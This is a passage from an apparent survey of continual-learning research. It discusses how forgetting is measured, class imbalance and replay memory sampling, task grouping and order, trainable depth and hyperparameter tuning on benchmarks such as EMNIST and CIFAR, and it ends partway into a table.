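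The measure also hides some failures. A network that outputs "8" or "9" for every digit at the end of Split MNIST can still score well on the first pair if the test allows only "0" and "1", as in Farquhar and Gal's experiment with blocked outputs. Cumulative forgetting is therefore most useful when reported with accuracy over all classes.

Another approach is to count which wrong labels a network gives. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* for language models that learned to name relations in sentences. There were 40 relations in eight tasks, and some differed from a later one by a single word, as "city of residence" does from "city of death". Kim and Choi call it absorption when a network starts giving the later label to examples of the earlier class.

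Kim and Choi measured this for eight relations that the models learned before a near-duplicate. Each method got 72 to 96 per cent of these right just after learning them. By the end of the sequence, the seven other methods got between 0.9 and 63 per cent right and gave the near-duplicate's label to between 9 and 40.5 per cent of the examples. Kim and Choi's method, which detects such collisions during training, got 76.6 per cent right and gave the near-duplicate's label to 2.8 per cent. They point out that average accuracy over 40 classes barely changes when a model loses one of them.

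These relations, like C and c, arrive one after the other, but a sentence usually contains enough information to tell a place of death from a place of residence. The low absorption rate of Kim and Choi's method shows that most of the errors between them were avoidable. For letters, the rate at which a jointly trained network confuses C and c gives an estimate of the unavoidable errors.

### A class-incremental test on merged letters

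Erden's *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on forgetting with merged letters. Its system, the Modeller, does not use gradients. It describes each character by the points where its outline changes direction and how these points relate to one another. A new unit starts as the complete description of one image, and the system then removes whatever does not recur in later images of the same letter. Removing a requirement can only make a description easier to satisfy, so images that matched before should still match. In a check on MNIST, about 97 per cent of these matches held.

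Erden used the Letters version with its 26 merged classes. Training cycled through the alphabet 20 times, with five images of each letter per cycle, so each letter had only 100 training images. Other runs used the same number of images in a "long gap" order, where each letter came back after long absences, or a "blocked" order, where all the images of a letter came consecutively. Erden compared the Modeller with three regularisation methods and plain training on a fully connected network. One of the three, memory aware synapses, is related to synaptic intelligence.

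| Method | Repeated cycles | Long gap | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | 62% | 63% | 30% |
| Memory aware synapses | 48% | 22% | 5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 29% | 4% | 4% |
| Plain training | 29% | 7% | 4% |

Chance is 3.8 per cent, so when letters never returned, every system except the Modeller had forgotten nearly all of them. The same kind of fully connected network reached 76.3 per cent when trained on the mixed data. Erden also measured how much of its accuracy on a letter each system kept until that letter came up again. In an early cycle, the Modeller kept 72 per cent and memory aware synapses 14 per cent. By the tenth cycle, they kept 95 and 60 per cent, because repeating the letters works like replay. Confusing C with c cannot explain any of these losses, because each label covers both cases.

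The test set had only ten images per letter, 260 in all. Each image accounts for ten percentage points of its letter's accuracy, and chance alone can move a single run's overall score by about three points. With repeated cycles, the Modeller's average lead over ten runs was 14 points, well outside that range. Erden also chose the rival methods' settings by their scores on the test images, which favours those methods.

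The scores are harder to compare with others because Erden filtered the images. The Modeller needs characters drawn as one connected shape, so Erden dropped the rest, about 3 per cent of EMNIST, for every method. This excludes any i or j whose dot counts as a separate piece, and the dot is one of the few marks that distinguish an i from an l, the most confusing pair in the dataset.

The Modeller found letters harder to classify than digits even with the same number of classes, scoring 66 per cent on ten letters and 87.4 per cent on the ten MNIST digits. Erden attributes the gap to its limited set of features, which cannot separate some letters. Putting capital and lower-case shapes in one class may add to the difficulty, though the units he inspected suggest that the Modeller can handle both. For the letter r, one unit responded to nearly every example of either case, while another responded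 to 82 per cent of a group that was mostly capitals and 13 per cent of the lower-case examples.

Since Erden tested only merged classes, his results cannot show how merging affects forgetting. No published study seems to have compared forgetting on merged and unmerged versions of EMNIST. An experimenter could make this comparison with one training run, by training a network on ByClass and scoring every test twice, once requiring the correct case and once accepting either case for the 15 merged letters. The difference between the two forgetting scores would measure how much of the apparent forgetting came from confusing upper and lower case.

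## Balanced and unbalanced classes

Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Letters and Balanced versions of EMNIST have the same number of images in every class, and MNIST is nearly balanced. The full NIST collection from which EMNIST is drawn is unbalanced, with 402,953 digits, 220,304 capitals and 190,998 small letters among its 814,255 characters. Cohen and colleagues report that each letter appears roughly as often as it does in English, so common letters have many more images than rare ones. On average, a digit class has about 40,300 images and a letter class about 7,900.

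If every class has the same number of images, each gets the same amount of training, the same weight in the score and, if the method stores old images, the same share of the memory. By contrast, one pass over the full collection gives a digit about five times as many training steps as a typical letter. Imbalance also affects the output layer. If output k has a bias (a constant added to its score), training settles where the slope of the loss with respect to that bias, p(k) − y(k), averages to zero. The average probability that the network gives to a class then equals that class's share of the training images. When an image is ambiguous, the network therefore tends to favour the more common class, which helps if the test images come in the same proportions and hurts the rare classes if they don't.

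### Counting images or counting classes

If n(c) is the number of test images in class c, a(c) the accuracy on them and C the number of classes, there are two ways to combine the accuracies:

accuracy per image = [sum of n(c) × a(c)] ÷ [sum of n(c)]

accuracy per class = [sum of a(c)] ÷ C

Accuracy over all test images and the mean of the per-class accuracies are equal on a balanced test set, so a paper on Split CIFAR-10 need not specify which one it uses. They can differ widely on the full EMNIST collection, for example if a network learns digits, capitals and small letters as three tasks and ends up with every digit right and every letter wrong, or the reverse. The usual average accuracy, which weights tasks equally, then gives a third value.

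| What the network kept | Each image counts equally | Each task counts equally | Each of the 62 classes counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the digits | 49.5% | 33.3% | 16.1% |
| Only the letters | 50.5% | 66.7% | 83.9% |

Losing all 52 letters lowers the per-image score about as much as losing the ten digits. That score may be the right measure for a machine that reads forms with this mix of characters, since it estimates how many errors the machine will make, but it is a poor measure of how many classes the network can still recognize.

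A dataset with the same number of images per label can still have more of one letter shape than another. EMNIST Letters has 5,600 images of each letter, with capital and small forms under one label, but Cohen and colleagues do not say how many are capitals. Capitals make up 54 per cent of all the letters in the full collection, and the share may be very different for individual letters. If 90 per cent of the Gs were capitals, a network that completely forgot the small g would lose at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on that letter. An experimenter could probably find the split by matching the images to those in ByClass, where the labels record the case.

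### How a replay memory fills up

Many replay methods choose what to store by reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of a stream of unknown length. A memory with room for m images stores the first m. After that, it accepts the nth image with probability m/n and puts it in place of a randomly chosen stored one. Every image seen so far then has the same chance, m/n, of being in the memory. To see why, take an image that was there with probability m/(n − 1) before the nth arrived. It gets overwritten with probability (m/n) × (1/m) = 1/n, so it remains with probability

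[m/(n − 1)] × [(n − 1)/n] = m/n

The method needs no information about tasks or classes, but its memory holds classes in roughly the same proportions as the stream. With 1,000 slots and the full EMNIST collection, it would hold about 50 images of each digit and an average of about ten of each letter class, with fewer of the rare letters. A balanced memory would hold about 16 images of each class.

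*Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Chrysakis and Moens, 2020) proposed class-balancing reservoir sampling, which evens out the classes in memory. Like ordinary reservoir sampling, it stores every image until the memory is full. After that, if a new image's class is not, and has never been, the largest in memory, the image replaces a random one from the largest class. Otherwise, it can only replace an image of its own class, with probability (stored images of the class) ÷ (images of the class seen so far), which is reservoir sampling within the class.

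If the memory has 500 slots and thousands of T-shirts arrive before thousands of trousers, T-shirts first fill every slot. Each new pair of trousers then replaces a T-shirt until there are 250 of each, after which trousers only replace other trousers. Pullovers that arrive later take slots from whichever class is largest at that moment. Chrysakis and Moens prove that the memory keeps every image of any class with fewer than m/C images in the stream, where m is the number of slots and C is the number of classes.

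### Tests on unbalanced streams

*Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) reports that reservoir sampling had very low accuracy on the under-represented tasks of an unbalanced Split MNIST. The paper's method prioritises storing images whose gradients point in different directions, and gained up to 15 per cent.

Chrysakis and Moens compared both methods with theirs on more extreme streams. They kept 1, 3.2, 10, 31.6 or 100 per cent of each class's images, assigning the percentages at random, and presented one class at a time. Each batch of ten new images arrived only once, but they updated the network five times on it. They used the standard test sets. The memory held 500 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, where the network was a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten streams.

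| What the memory keeps | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Reservoir sample | 67.9 | 64.1 | 54.7 |
| Images with varied gradients | 74.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Class-balancing reservoir | 83.3 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The image counts explain most of the gap. A Fashion-MNIST stream of this kind has about 17,500 images, and the two rarest classes have 60 each. A reservoir of 500 keeps, on average, 1.7 images of each rare class, and about one time in six it keeps none of a given one. The class-balancing version keeps about 50 images of each. Choosing images by their gradients helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but took about 15 times as long per batch on MNIST as the other methods.

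All the methods in the table used weighted replay, which draws stored images of rare classes more often to compensate for their small numbers. In a separate comparison on MNIST with 1,000 slots, weighted replay raised reservoir sampling from 71.3 to 76.3 per cent but made almost no difference to the class-balancing memory (86.0 and 86.1). Drawing the same two images more often can't replace the 48 that the reservoir discarded. The storage rule matters less when the memory is large. On Fashion-MNIST, the class-balancing memory led by 13 points with 100 slots but by only two with 5,000.

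The choice isn't only between proportional and equal shares. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, set the target share of class i to

n(i)^ρ ÷ [sum over all classes j of n(j)^ρ]

where n(i) is the number of its images so far. With ρ = 1 the shares are proportional, and with ρ = 0 they are equal. For two classes with 900 and 100 images, ρ = 1 gives 90 and 10 per cent of the memory, ρ = 0.5 gives 75 and 25, and ρ = 0 gives 50 each. Trying values from −1 to 1, Kim and colleagues found that the network did best near equal shares.

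The test used photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. It split 70 kinds into four tasks and used a pretrained network and a memory of 2,000 images. The scores are mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Training | More than 900 images | 200 to 900 images | Fewer than 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
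| Reservoir sampling | 67.9 | 50.4 | 26.9 |
| Near-equal shares | 67.5 | 55.2 | 39.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 77.3 | 55.0 | 24.2 |

Giving classes near-equal shares in replay barely lowered accuracy on the common classes and raised it by 13 points on the rare ones. It also did better than joint training on the rare classes, because joint training used the data in their natural proportions. Joint training on unbalanced data is therefore a doubtful upper bound for a test that counts classes equally. EWC also forgot rare classes more than common ones, so the problem is not limited to replay.

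### Long-tailed versions of the benchmarks

A long-tailed dataset has a few classes with many examples and many classes with few. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, made one from CIFAR-100 by reducing the class sizes exponentially from 500 training images to five. They put half the classes in the first task and divided the rest among later ones. In one version the classes come from largest to smallest, so the first task contains about 91 per cent of the training images. In the other they come in random order. The test set has the same number of images for each class.

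Joint training accuracy fell from 68.6 per cent on the full dataset to 36.9 per cent on the long-tailed one. Part of that fall comes from having less data, since the long-tailed set has only about 10,900 images instead of 50,000. Training on a balanced set of the same size, with 109 images per class, would separate the effect of imbalance from that of dataset size.

The imbalance also changed which methods looked best. On the balanced data, the methods ranked in a similar order on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the long-tailed data, a replay method called LUCIR beat another called PODNET on CIFAR-100 but lost to it on the ImageNet subset.

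The standard remedies for unbalanced data can backfire when classes arrive over time. *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning* (2026) warns that weighting the loss by class, or repeating images of rare classes, often increases the interference between old and new classes. In a related example, Liu and colleagues retrained the output layer after each task, sampling every class equally often. LUCIR's accuracy fell from 34.6 to 23.4 per cent on the randomly ordered tail and from 58.7 to 26.3 per cent on balanced CIFAR-100, because changing the old output weights damaged what the network had learned in later tasks. When they froze those weights and learned one scaling factor per class instead, accuracy rose to 39.0 and 60.6 per cent.

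The improvement on balanced data is more informative for the small benchmarks, where new images far outnumber stored ones during training. In the last task of Split CIFAR-10, a memory of 200 images holds 25 of each old class, while the training set has 5,000 of each new class. Even if half of every batch comes from the memory, each old class makes up a sixteenth of the batch and each new class a quarter.

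"Long-tailed CIFAR-100" can also mean different datasets. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) keeps all the images for 30 per cent of the classes and five for each of the others. The largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, as in Liu and colleagues' version, but a class in the middle of the size ranking has five images instead of about 50, so the ratio alone is not enough to judge how hard the test is.

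### What a balanced stream hides

A balanced test can hide a difference between two storage rules. Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, allowed a memory of 100 images and told the network the task at test time. They compared random storage with and without equal shares per class. On a balanced stream the two scored 59.5 and 59.0 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On a long-tailed stream, random storage scored 52.9 per cent with equal shares and 44.7 without. Choosing more representative images within each class added only about two more points.

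The result makes sense because a random sample of a balanced stream is already roughly balanced. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) found the same pattern in *Beyond Class Marginals*. Balanced storage added 0.15 points on balanced CIFAR-100, which could be chance, and 1.86 points when the largest class in each task had ten times as many images as the smallest. The second gain is large in relative terms, because plain reservoir sampling reached only about 9 per cent on the unbalanced stream.

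Dai and colleagues were more interested in a subtler imbalance, in how long a class waits between appearances in the replay batches. With C classes in the memory and b different classes drawn at random for each batch, the chance that a class waits more than g steps is

(1 − b/C)^g

When replay draws classes at random, with 100 classes and batches of eight, a class waits 12.5 steps on average between appearances, but 1.5 per cent of waits are longer than 50 steps. The longest in a simulation of 3,000 steps was 117. Dai and colleagues replaced the random draw with a shuffled deck, in which every class comes up once before any comes up again. This limits the wait to 2 × ⌈C/b⌉ − 1 steps, where C is the number of classes, b is the batch size and the brackets mean rounding up. The limit in this case is 25 steps. On their main streams, with reservoir storage, the deck raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7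 points over balanced random draws. They saw no material gain on CIFAR-10 with a replay batch of 32, because all ten classes fit in every batch. A ten-class benchmark cannot show this effect unless the replay batch is very small.

### Unequal forgetting with equal numbers

Even when all classes have the same number of images and the same share of the memory, a network forgets some classes much more than others. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar studied this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026). They varied the class order, the number of classes per task (10, 20 or 50 per cent of the total) and the share of each old class's images kept in memory (8, 20 or 40 per cent). They sampled 1,200 training steps from all the combinations, each the second or third task of a sequence.

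Forgetting was measured for each class as the share of its original accuracy that it had lost. The Forgetting Range is the difference in forgetting between the most and least forgotten classes. The Forgetting Half-Gap is the difference in average forgetting between the more forgotten half of the classes and the other half.

| | Forgetting Range | Forgetting Half-Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, second task | 0.59 | 0.25 |
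| CIFAR-100, third task | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, second task | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, third task | 0.71 | 0.27 |

In 12 per cent of the steps, the least forgotten class improved slightly while the most forgotten class in the same network lost a lot of accuracy. Some of this spread must be noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Chance alone moves a class's measured accuracy by several points, and the range compares only the two extremes. The range also tends to grow with the number of classes compared, which may explain why it rises from the second task to the third while the Half-Gap barely changes. But noise can't account for most of the effect, because Tamajo and colleagues could predict which classes would be forgotten more.

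Their best predictor compares two gradients for each old class, both taken at the last layer. Let g be the gradient on all the original images of the class and r the gradient on its stored images. The interference at one moment in training is

−[(r − g) · g] ÷ ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g is (1, 0) and r is (0.2, 0.5), the interference is 0.8, which means that the stored images supply only a fifth of the push that the class needs. A network that has memorised its few stored images produces almost no gradient on them, so the interference is then close to its full value, ‖g‖. Tamajo and colleagues added this up over checkpoints during the task. On CIFAR-100, the ranking of classes by this sum matched their ranking by forgetting with a correlation of 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 means the same order. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.56 to 0.68.

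A measure of how strongly the new classes push against an old class's output weights also predicted forgetting, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100. Adding it and a third measure, for the errors in the other old classes' stored images, raised the correlation on Tiny ImageNet to between 0.72 and 0.77. To test whether the new classes cause the mismatch between stored and original images, Tamajo and colleagues reran the same task, changing only the new classes. When the new classes pushed harder against an old class, its stored images tended to become a worse substitute for the originals, so which classes a network forgets depends partly on what it learns next.

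A learner that has discarded its old data cannot compute any of these predictors, since g requires all the original images. The predictors are useful for diagnosis, and they suggest that the most vulnerable classes should get more than an equal share of the memory. But the memory has to be filled before the next classes arrive. Chrysakis and Moens call equal shares a prior belief that all classes are equally difficult and important, which they adopt for lack of anything more specific.

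Average accuracy cannot show whether a network has forgotten whole classes, even on a balanced test set. A network scores 50 per cent if it gets half the images in every class right, but also if it gets every image right in half the classes and none in the rest.

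## Task grouping, task order and training settings

Which classes a network forgets depends partly on what it learns next, so grouping or ordering the classes differently can change the measured forgetting even when the images and labels stay the same. A benchmark's name does not specify most of these choices. Ten classes can form five pairs in 945 ways, and the pairs can come in 120 orders, so Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 each have 113,400 possible task sequences. Papers also differ in how many layers they train, how long they train them, and how they choose settings such as λ, the strength of the penalty in EWC.

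### Which classes go together

CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The usual split into consecutive pairs never puts an animal and a vehicle in the same task, so no task requires the network to distinguish animals from vehicles. Only 45 of the 945 possible pairings, or one in 21, have this property.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how the mix of classes affects forgetting. They first used a coarser split of CIFAR-10 into two tasks, with airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer in the first and the other five classes in the second. Each task had its own output head. They trained three kinds of convolutional network for about 30 passes over each task, long enough to fit the training images perfectly. The table gives accuracy on the first task in per cent, where guessing would score 20.

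| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after learning the first task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After also learning the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| New linear classifier on the network's activations | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| The same on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

For the third row, they froze the network after the second task and trained a linear classifier to recognise the first five classes from the activations in its layers. In ResNet and VGG, this classifier came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy, so most of the information about the old classes was still there. This method can measure what remains, but it can't remedy forgetting in a continual learner, which no longer has the old images needed to train the classifier.

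Most of the forgetting came from changes in the layers nearest the output. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset those layers to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose sharply, while resetting the lowest layers helped much less. Relearning was also fast. A ResNet trained for 90 passes on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 on the first again did better on the first task than a ResNet trained on it for all 270 passes.

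They then varied the similarity of the tasks, and two experiments gave opposite results. In one, the network learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, and then learned either two more animals (cats and horses) or two vehicles (airplanes and automobiles). It forgot less when the second task was also about animals. In the other, the first task had four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks), followed by the same choice of second task. Learning cats and horses then hurt performance on deer and dogs more than on ships and trucks. Learning airplanes and automobiles hurt performance on ships and trucks more, except in VGG, where the effect on trucks was like the effect on the animals.

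Based on the finding about layers, suppose that only the last layer changes during the second task. A training step on a new image then changes an old image's scores in proportion to the overlap between their activations (multiplied unit by unit and added up), as it did for a 9 and a 1 in Split MNIST. In a made-up example, a network with one output has learned to give deer a high score, meaning the first class of a pair, and dogs a low score, meaning the second. A deer produces the activations (1, 1, 0), a horse (0.8, 1, 0) and a ship (0, 0, 1).

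| New image and its label | Overlap with deer | Effect on the deer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, either label | 0 | none |
| Horse, labelled "first" | 1.8 | rises, so deer stay right |
| Horse, labelled "second" | 1.8 | falls, so deer drift towards "dog" |

Training on a new task does not affect the old answers if the two tasks share no features, and it reinforces them if the tasks share both features and answers. Interference is greatest when the tasks share features but need different answers. If each task has its own head, the conflict moves to the layers below the heads. Ramasesh and colleagues show that the change in the old answers is then also proportional to the similarity between the two heads' weights.

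This explains both experiments if similarity means overlap inside the network, not how alike the images look to a person. A network trained only to separate deer from dogs has not learned to represent vehicles differently, so airplanes activate many of the same units as the animals. Training on deer, dogs, ships and trucks together teaches the network to separate animals from vehicles, so learning new vehicles later causes little forgetting of the animals.

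Ramasesh and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they added a third answer, "other", to the first task and filled it with images of CIFAR-10 classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. Second, they created a series of second tasks by blending the old images and labels with new, dissimilar ones in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. Blended photographs are artificial, but this account predicts that result, since a copy of the old task has no conflict with it and a very different task has no overlap.

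The usual CIFAR-10 split starts with two vehicles, continues with six animals and ends with two more vehicles. The network therefore reaches the animal tasks without having had to separate vehicles from animals, and a split that mixed them from the start might show less forgetting. Nobody seems to have compared the two splits on the five-task version.

The number of classes per task matters for a similar reason. Graldi and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet into five tasks of 2 classes, five tasks of 40 classes, or twenty tasks of 10 classes. More classes make each task more varied, so the tasks overlap more. With many classes per task, the hidden units changed little after the first task. Beyond a certain point, richer training, in which hidden units change more, also reduced forgetting, the opposite of the result on small tasks. Graldi and colleagues suggest that a varied first task acts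 like pretraining. Yet Korte and colleagues found that researchers use the name Split CIFAR-100 for versions with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task.

### The order of the tasks

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, point out that papers rarely state the task order behind their benchmark results. They measured its effect first on images of stripes, where each task was to sort patterns by their angle and spacing. With three tasks, swapping the second and third changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by 6. With six tasks, new random starting weights changed forgetting by about half a point, and a new order changed it significantly more.

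They then looked for good and bad orders on real images. For each pair of tasks j and k they computed

c(j, k) = g_k · (H_j g_k)

Here g_k is the gradient of task k's loss at the weights that solve task j, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of task j's loss at the same weights. c is large when the first step towards task k would sharply increase task j's loss. Adding up c over consecutive tasks gives a total for each order, and there were few enough tasks to check every order and take the lowest and highest totals.

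They expected the lowest total to cause the least forgetting, but the highest total did. The table gives the differences in average forgetting for plain sequential training, in percentage points.

| Sequence | Lowest total compared with a random order | Highest total compared with a random order | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 pairs | +4.6 | −5.3 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 pairs | +6.3 | −4.3 | 10.5 |
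| CIFAR-100, 10 pairs | +0.9 | −2.6 | 3.5 |

The gap between the best and worst orders was statistically significant on all three datasets, but the best order beat a random one significantly only on MNIST. The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 gap as 1.1 points, evidently a misprint, since the two differences from a random order add up to 10.6. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100. Bell and Lawrence link this to the longer sequence, though the dataset changed too.

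Their networks had a single yes-or-no output for all tasks, so this is a domain-incremental test. A ten-point gap in forgetting over five tasks corresponds to about eight points of average accuracy if the network learns each task equally well. In van de Ven and colleagues' domain-incremental test on Split MNIST, EWC beat plain training by three points. Two papers could therefore disagree about a method with an advantage that small just because they used different task orders.

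Bell and Lawrence suggest that the order with the highest total keeps consecutive tasks as far apart as possible and so reduces their overlap inside the network. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) derives a similar rule for a linear model, and a second rule that tasks should run from the least typical to the most typical. Both rules also held for fully connected and convolutional networks in task-incremental image tests. A learner that receives its data over time usually cannot use such rules, because they require information about every task before training starts. An experimenter can use them, and an order that looks arbitrary may happen to be favourable.

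### Where one task ends and the next begins

Digits have no natural sequence, so the experimenter chooses both the task order and the task boundaries. Korte and colleagues separated these choices using an artificial data stream. A small teacher network computes two numbers from ten inputs while its weights drift steadily along a fixed path. A larger student network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with no protection against forgetting. The experimenter chooses how many tasks to divide the path into, and each task uses the teacher's weights from one point on the path. The total was always 10,000 training examples, so five tasks had 2,000 each, ten had 1,000 and fifty had 200.

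At the end they measured the student's error on every task. Splitting the stream into more tasks made the student better on the parts that resembled the last task, even when these came much earlier, and worse on the parts that did not. Reversing the task order reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's position on the path and how well the student remembered it. Making the teacher drift further raised the overall error.

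Another test by Korte and colleagues supports the argument about shared features. The student forgot more when only the teacher's output layer drifted than when only the lower layers did. When the output layer drifts, the same inner features have to produce different answers. The experiments are small, with five random starts each, and the researchers leave the standard image benchmarks to future work.

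They also point out that a task boundary can change the forgetting score without changing the network. Suppose plain sequential training goes through three equal blocks of data, A, B and C.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.99 | | |
| After B | 0.80 | 0.99 | |
| After C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

If each block counts as a task, forgetting is 0.39, the average of 0.49 and 0.29. If A and B count as a single task, its accuracy falls from 0.895 to 0.60, so forgetting is about 0.30. The usual average accuracy also changes, from 0.73 to 0.79, because it gives each task the same weight. The training and every prediction are the same in both cases. But the grouping does affect training for methods that act at task boundaries, such as EWC, which measures the importance of each weight when a task ends.

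Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested this on 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech internet provider. They trained a network to forecast average connection duration for 100 addresses. They cut the records into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gave roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks, and kept the stream, model and training budget the same. Forecasting error, forgetting and backward transfer all changed substantially with window length for the four methods they compared: plain training, replay, EWC and learning without forgetting.

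They also propose a check that requires no training. It measures the differences between neighbouring tasks and between distant ones, then moves each task boundary slightly to see whether those differences change. A boundary near a sudden change in the data is fragile, because moving it by a few days puts the change into a different task. The nine-day windows were the most sensitive to these moves. Splits by label avoid this weakness because each digit belongs to a single class, but the choice of which labels share a task creates an equivalent problem. The same kind of check would work there if it swapped classes between tasks instead of moving dates.

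### How many layers train

Iordache and colleagues varied a setting that most comparisons keep fixed: how much of the network training can change. They used a ResNet18 with random starting weights, which has eight blocks of layers, and trained only the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. The remaining blocks kept their random values throughout. They ran five methods at each depth: online EWC, synaptic intelligence, learning without forgetting, GEM and DER. (For DER they cite a method that adds new parts to the network, but their settings and description match the replay of stored outputs by Buzzega and colleagues, which has the same initials.)

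The five datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST) and CIFAR-100. The first four had five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 had ten tasks of ten classes. All tests were task-incremental. Every method and depth was tested on the same eleven task orders, one standard and ten random. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for the shallowest and deepest settings on three of the datasets.

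| Method | MNIST, last block | MNIST, all blocks | Fashion-MNIST, last block | Fashion-MNIST, all blocks | CIFAR-100, last block | CIFAR-100, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC | 98 | 89 | 92 | 85 | 52 | 65 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 96 | 80 | 92 | 87 | 57 | 63 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99 | 99 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 80 |
| GEM | 96 | 95 | 97 | 94 | 52 | 71 |
| DER | 99 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 63 | 80 |

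On the two simpler datasets, training more layers mostly lowered accuracy. Random lower layers provide good enough features for telling two digits or two garments apart, so training them mainly adds learned weights that later tasks can overwrite. CIFAR-100 needs better features, and training more layers improved every method's accuracy on it.

To compare rankings, Iordache and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

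τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The five methods form ten pairs. In the CIFAR-100 columns of the table, six pairs keep their order between the shallowest and deepest settings, two reverse (synaptic intelligence against EWC and against GEM), and two are tied in one of the columns, so τ = (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

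Averaged over the eleven task orders, τ between depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, so about a quarter of the pairs switched places on Fashion-MNIST and a tenth on KMNIST. Agreement was lowest between the shallowest and deepest settings. It also varied with task order. On Fashion-MNIST, some orders gave nearly the same ranking at every depth, while others gave very different rankings.

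The CIFAR-100 reversals are the most convincing because accuracies varied by at most about two points between orders. Synaptic intelligence led GEM by five points when only the last block was trained and trailed it by eight when all blocks were trained. The Fashion-MNIST reversals are less convincing, even though τ is lower. GEM and DER lead in both Fashion-MNIST columns and learning without forgetting comes last, so the average ranking hardly changes. The low τ must come from individual orders, where the standard deviation of a method's accuracy reached eight points, more than the gaps between several of the methods. Some of those reversals would probably also occur between two runs at the same depth with different starting weights, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

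Tuning may also explain some of the changes in ranking, as Iordache and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same settings at every depth, including a λ of 5,000 for EWC. The scores suggest that these settings suited some depths badly. With all blocks training, EWC and synaptic intelligence reached 89 and 80 per cent on task-incremental Split MNIST, while van de Ven and colleagues got about 99 per cent from both with a small fully connected network and a tuned penalty. Without a run of plain sequential training at each depth, we also cannot tell whether the weaker methods helped at all.

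The study's explanation is that freezing some layers removes some of the directions in which the weights can move. A method's update combines a push to fit the new task with a push to protect the old ones, and the two may agree in the upper layers but conflict in the lower ones. For learning without forgetting on Fashion-MNIST, updates grew larger with depth and forgetting rose from 10 to 21 points. Larger updates went with more forgetting just as regularly for synaptic intelligence, but there were exceptions for online EWC, GEM and DER. The study covers only task-incremental tests and one network. Class-incremental rankings may respond differently, since much of the difficulty there is in the output layer.

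### Tuning on the sequence being tested

Most papers choose a method's settings by running the whole sequence many times and keeping the values that score best at the end. A continual learner could not do this, because it would need the data from every task before starting the first. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, add that many studies choose the settings by their scores on the test images rather than on separate validation data.

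Cha and Cho propose tuning settings on one dataset and testing on another with the same number of tasks and classes per task. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each in five class orders, and then used the best combination unchanged on new classes. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the recent class-incremental methods did worse than their published results suggested. Dynamically Expandable Representation, a 2021 method that adds a new set of features for every task, was the strongest overall among those trained from scratch. It beat FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, three later methods whose papers had reported a small lead over it.

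One set of their experiments isolates the effect of the tuning data. They always tested on the same 50 classes of CIFAR-100, but tuned the settings on either the other 50 classes or 50 classes of ImageNet. They split the classes into either ten tasks of five classes each, or six tasks with 25 classes in the first and five in each of the rest. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. Every method stored 1,000 old images, including BEEF in the cases where it ran.

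| Method | Ten tasks, tuned on CIFAR | Ten tasks, tuned on ImageNet | Six tasks, tuned on CIFAR | Six tasks, tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
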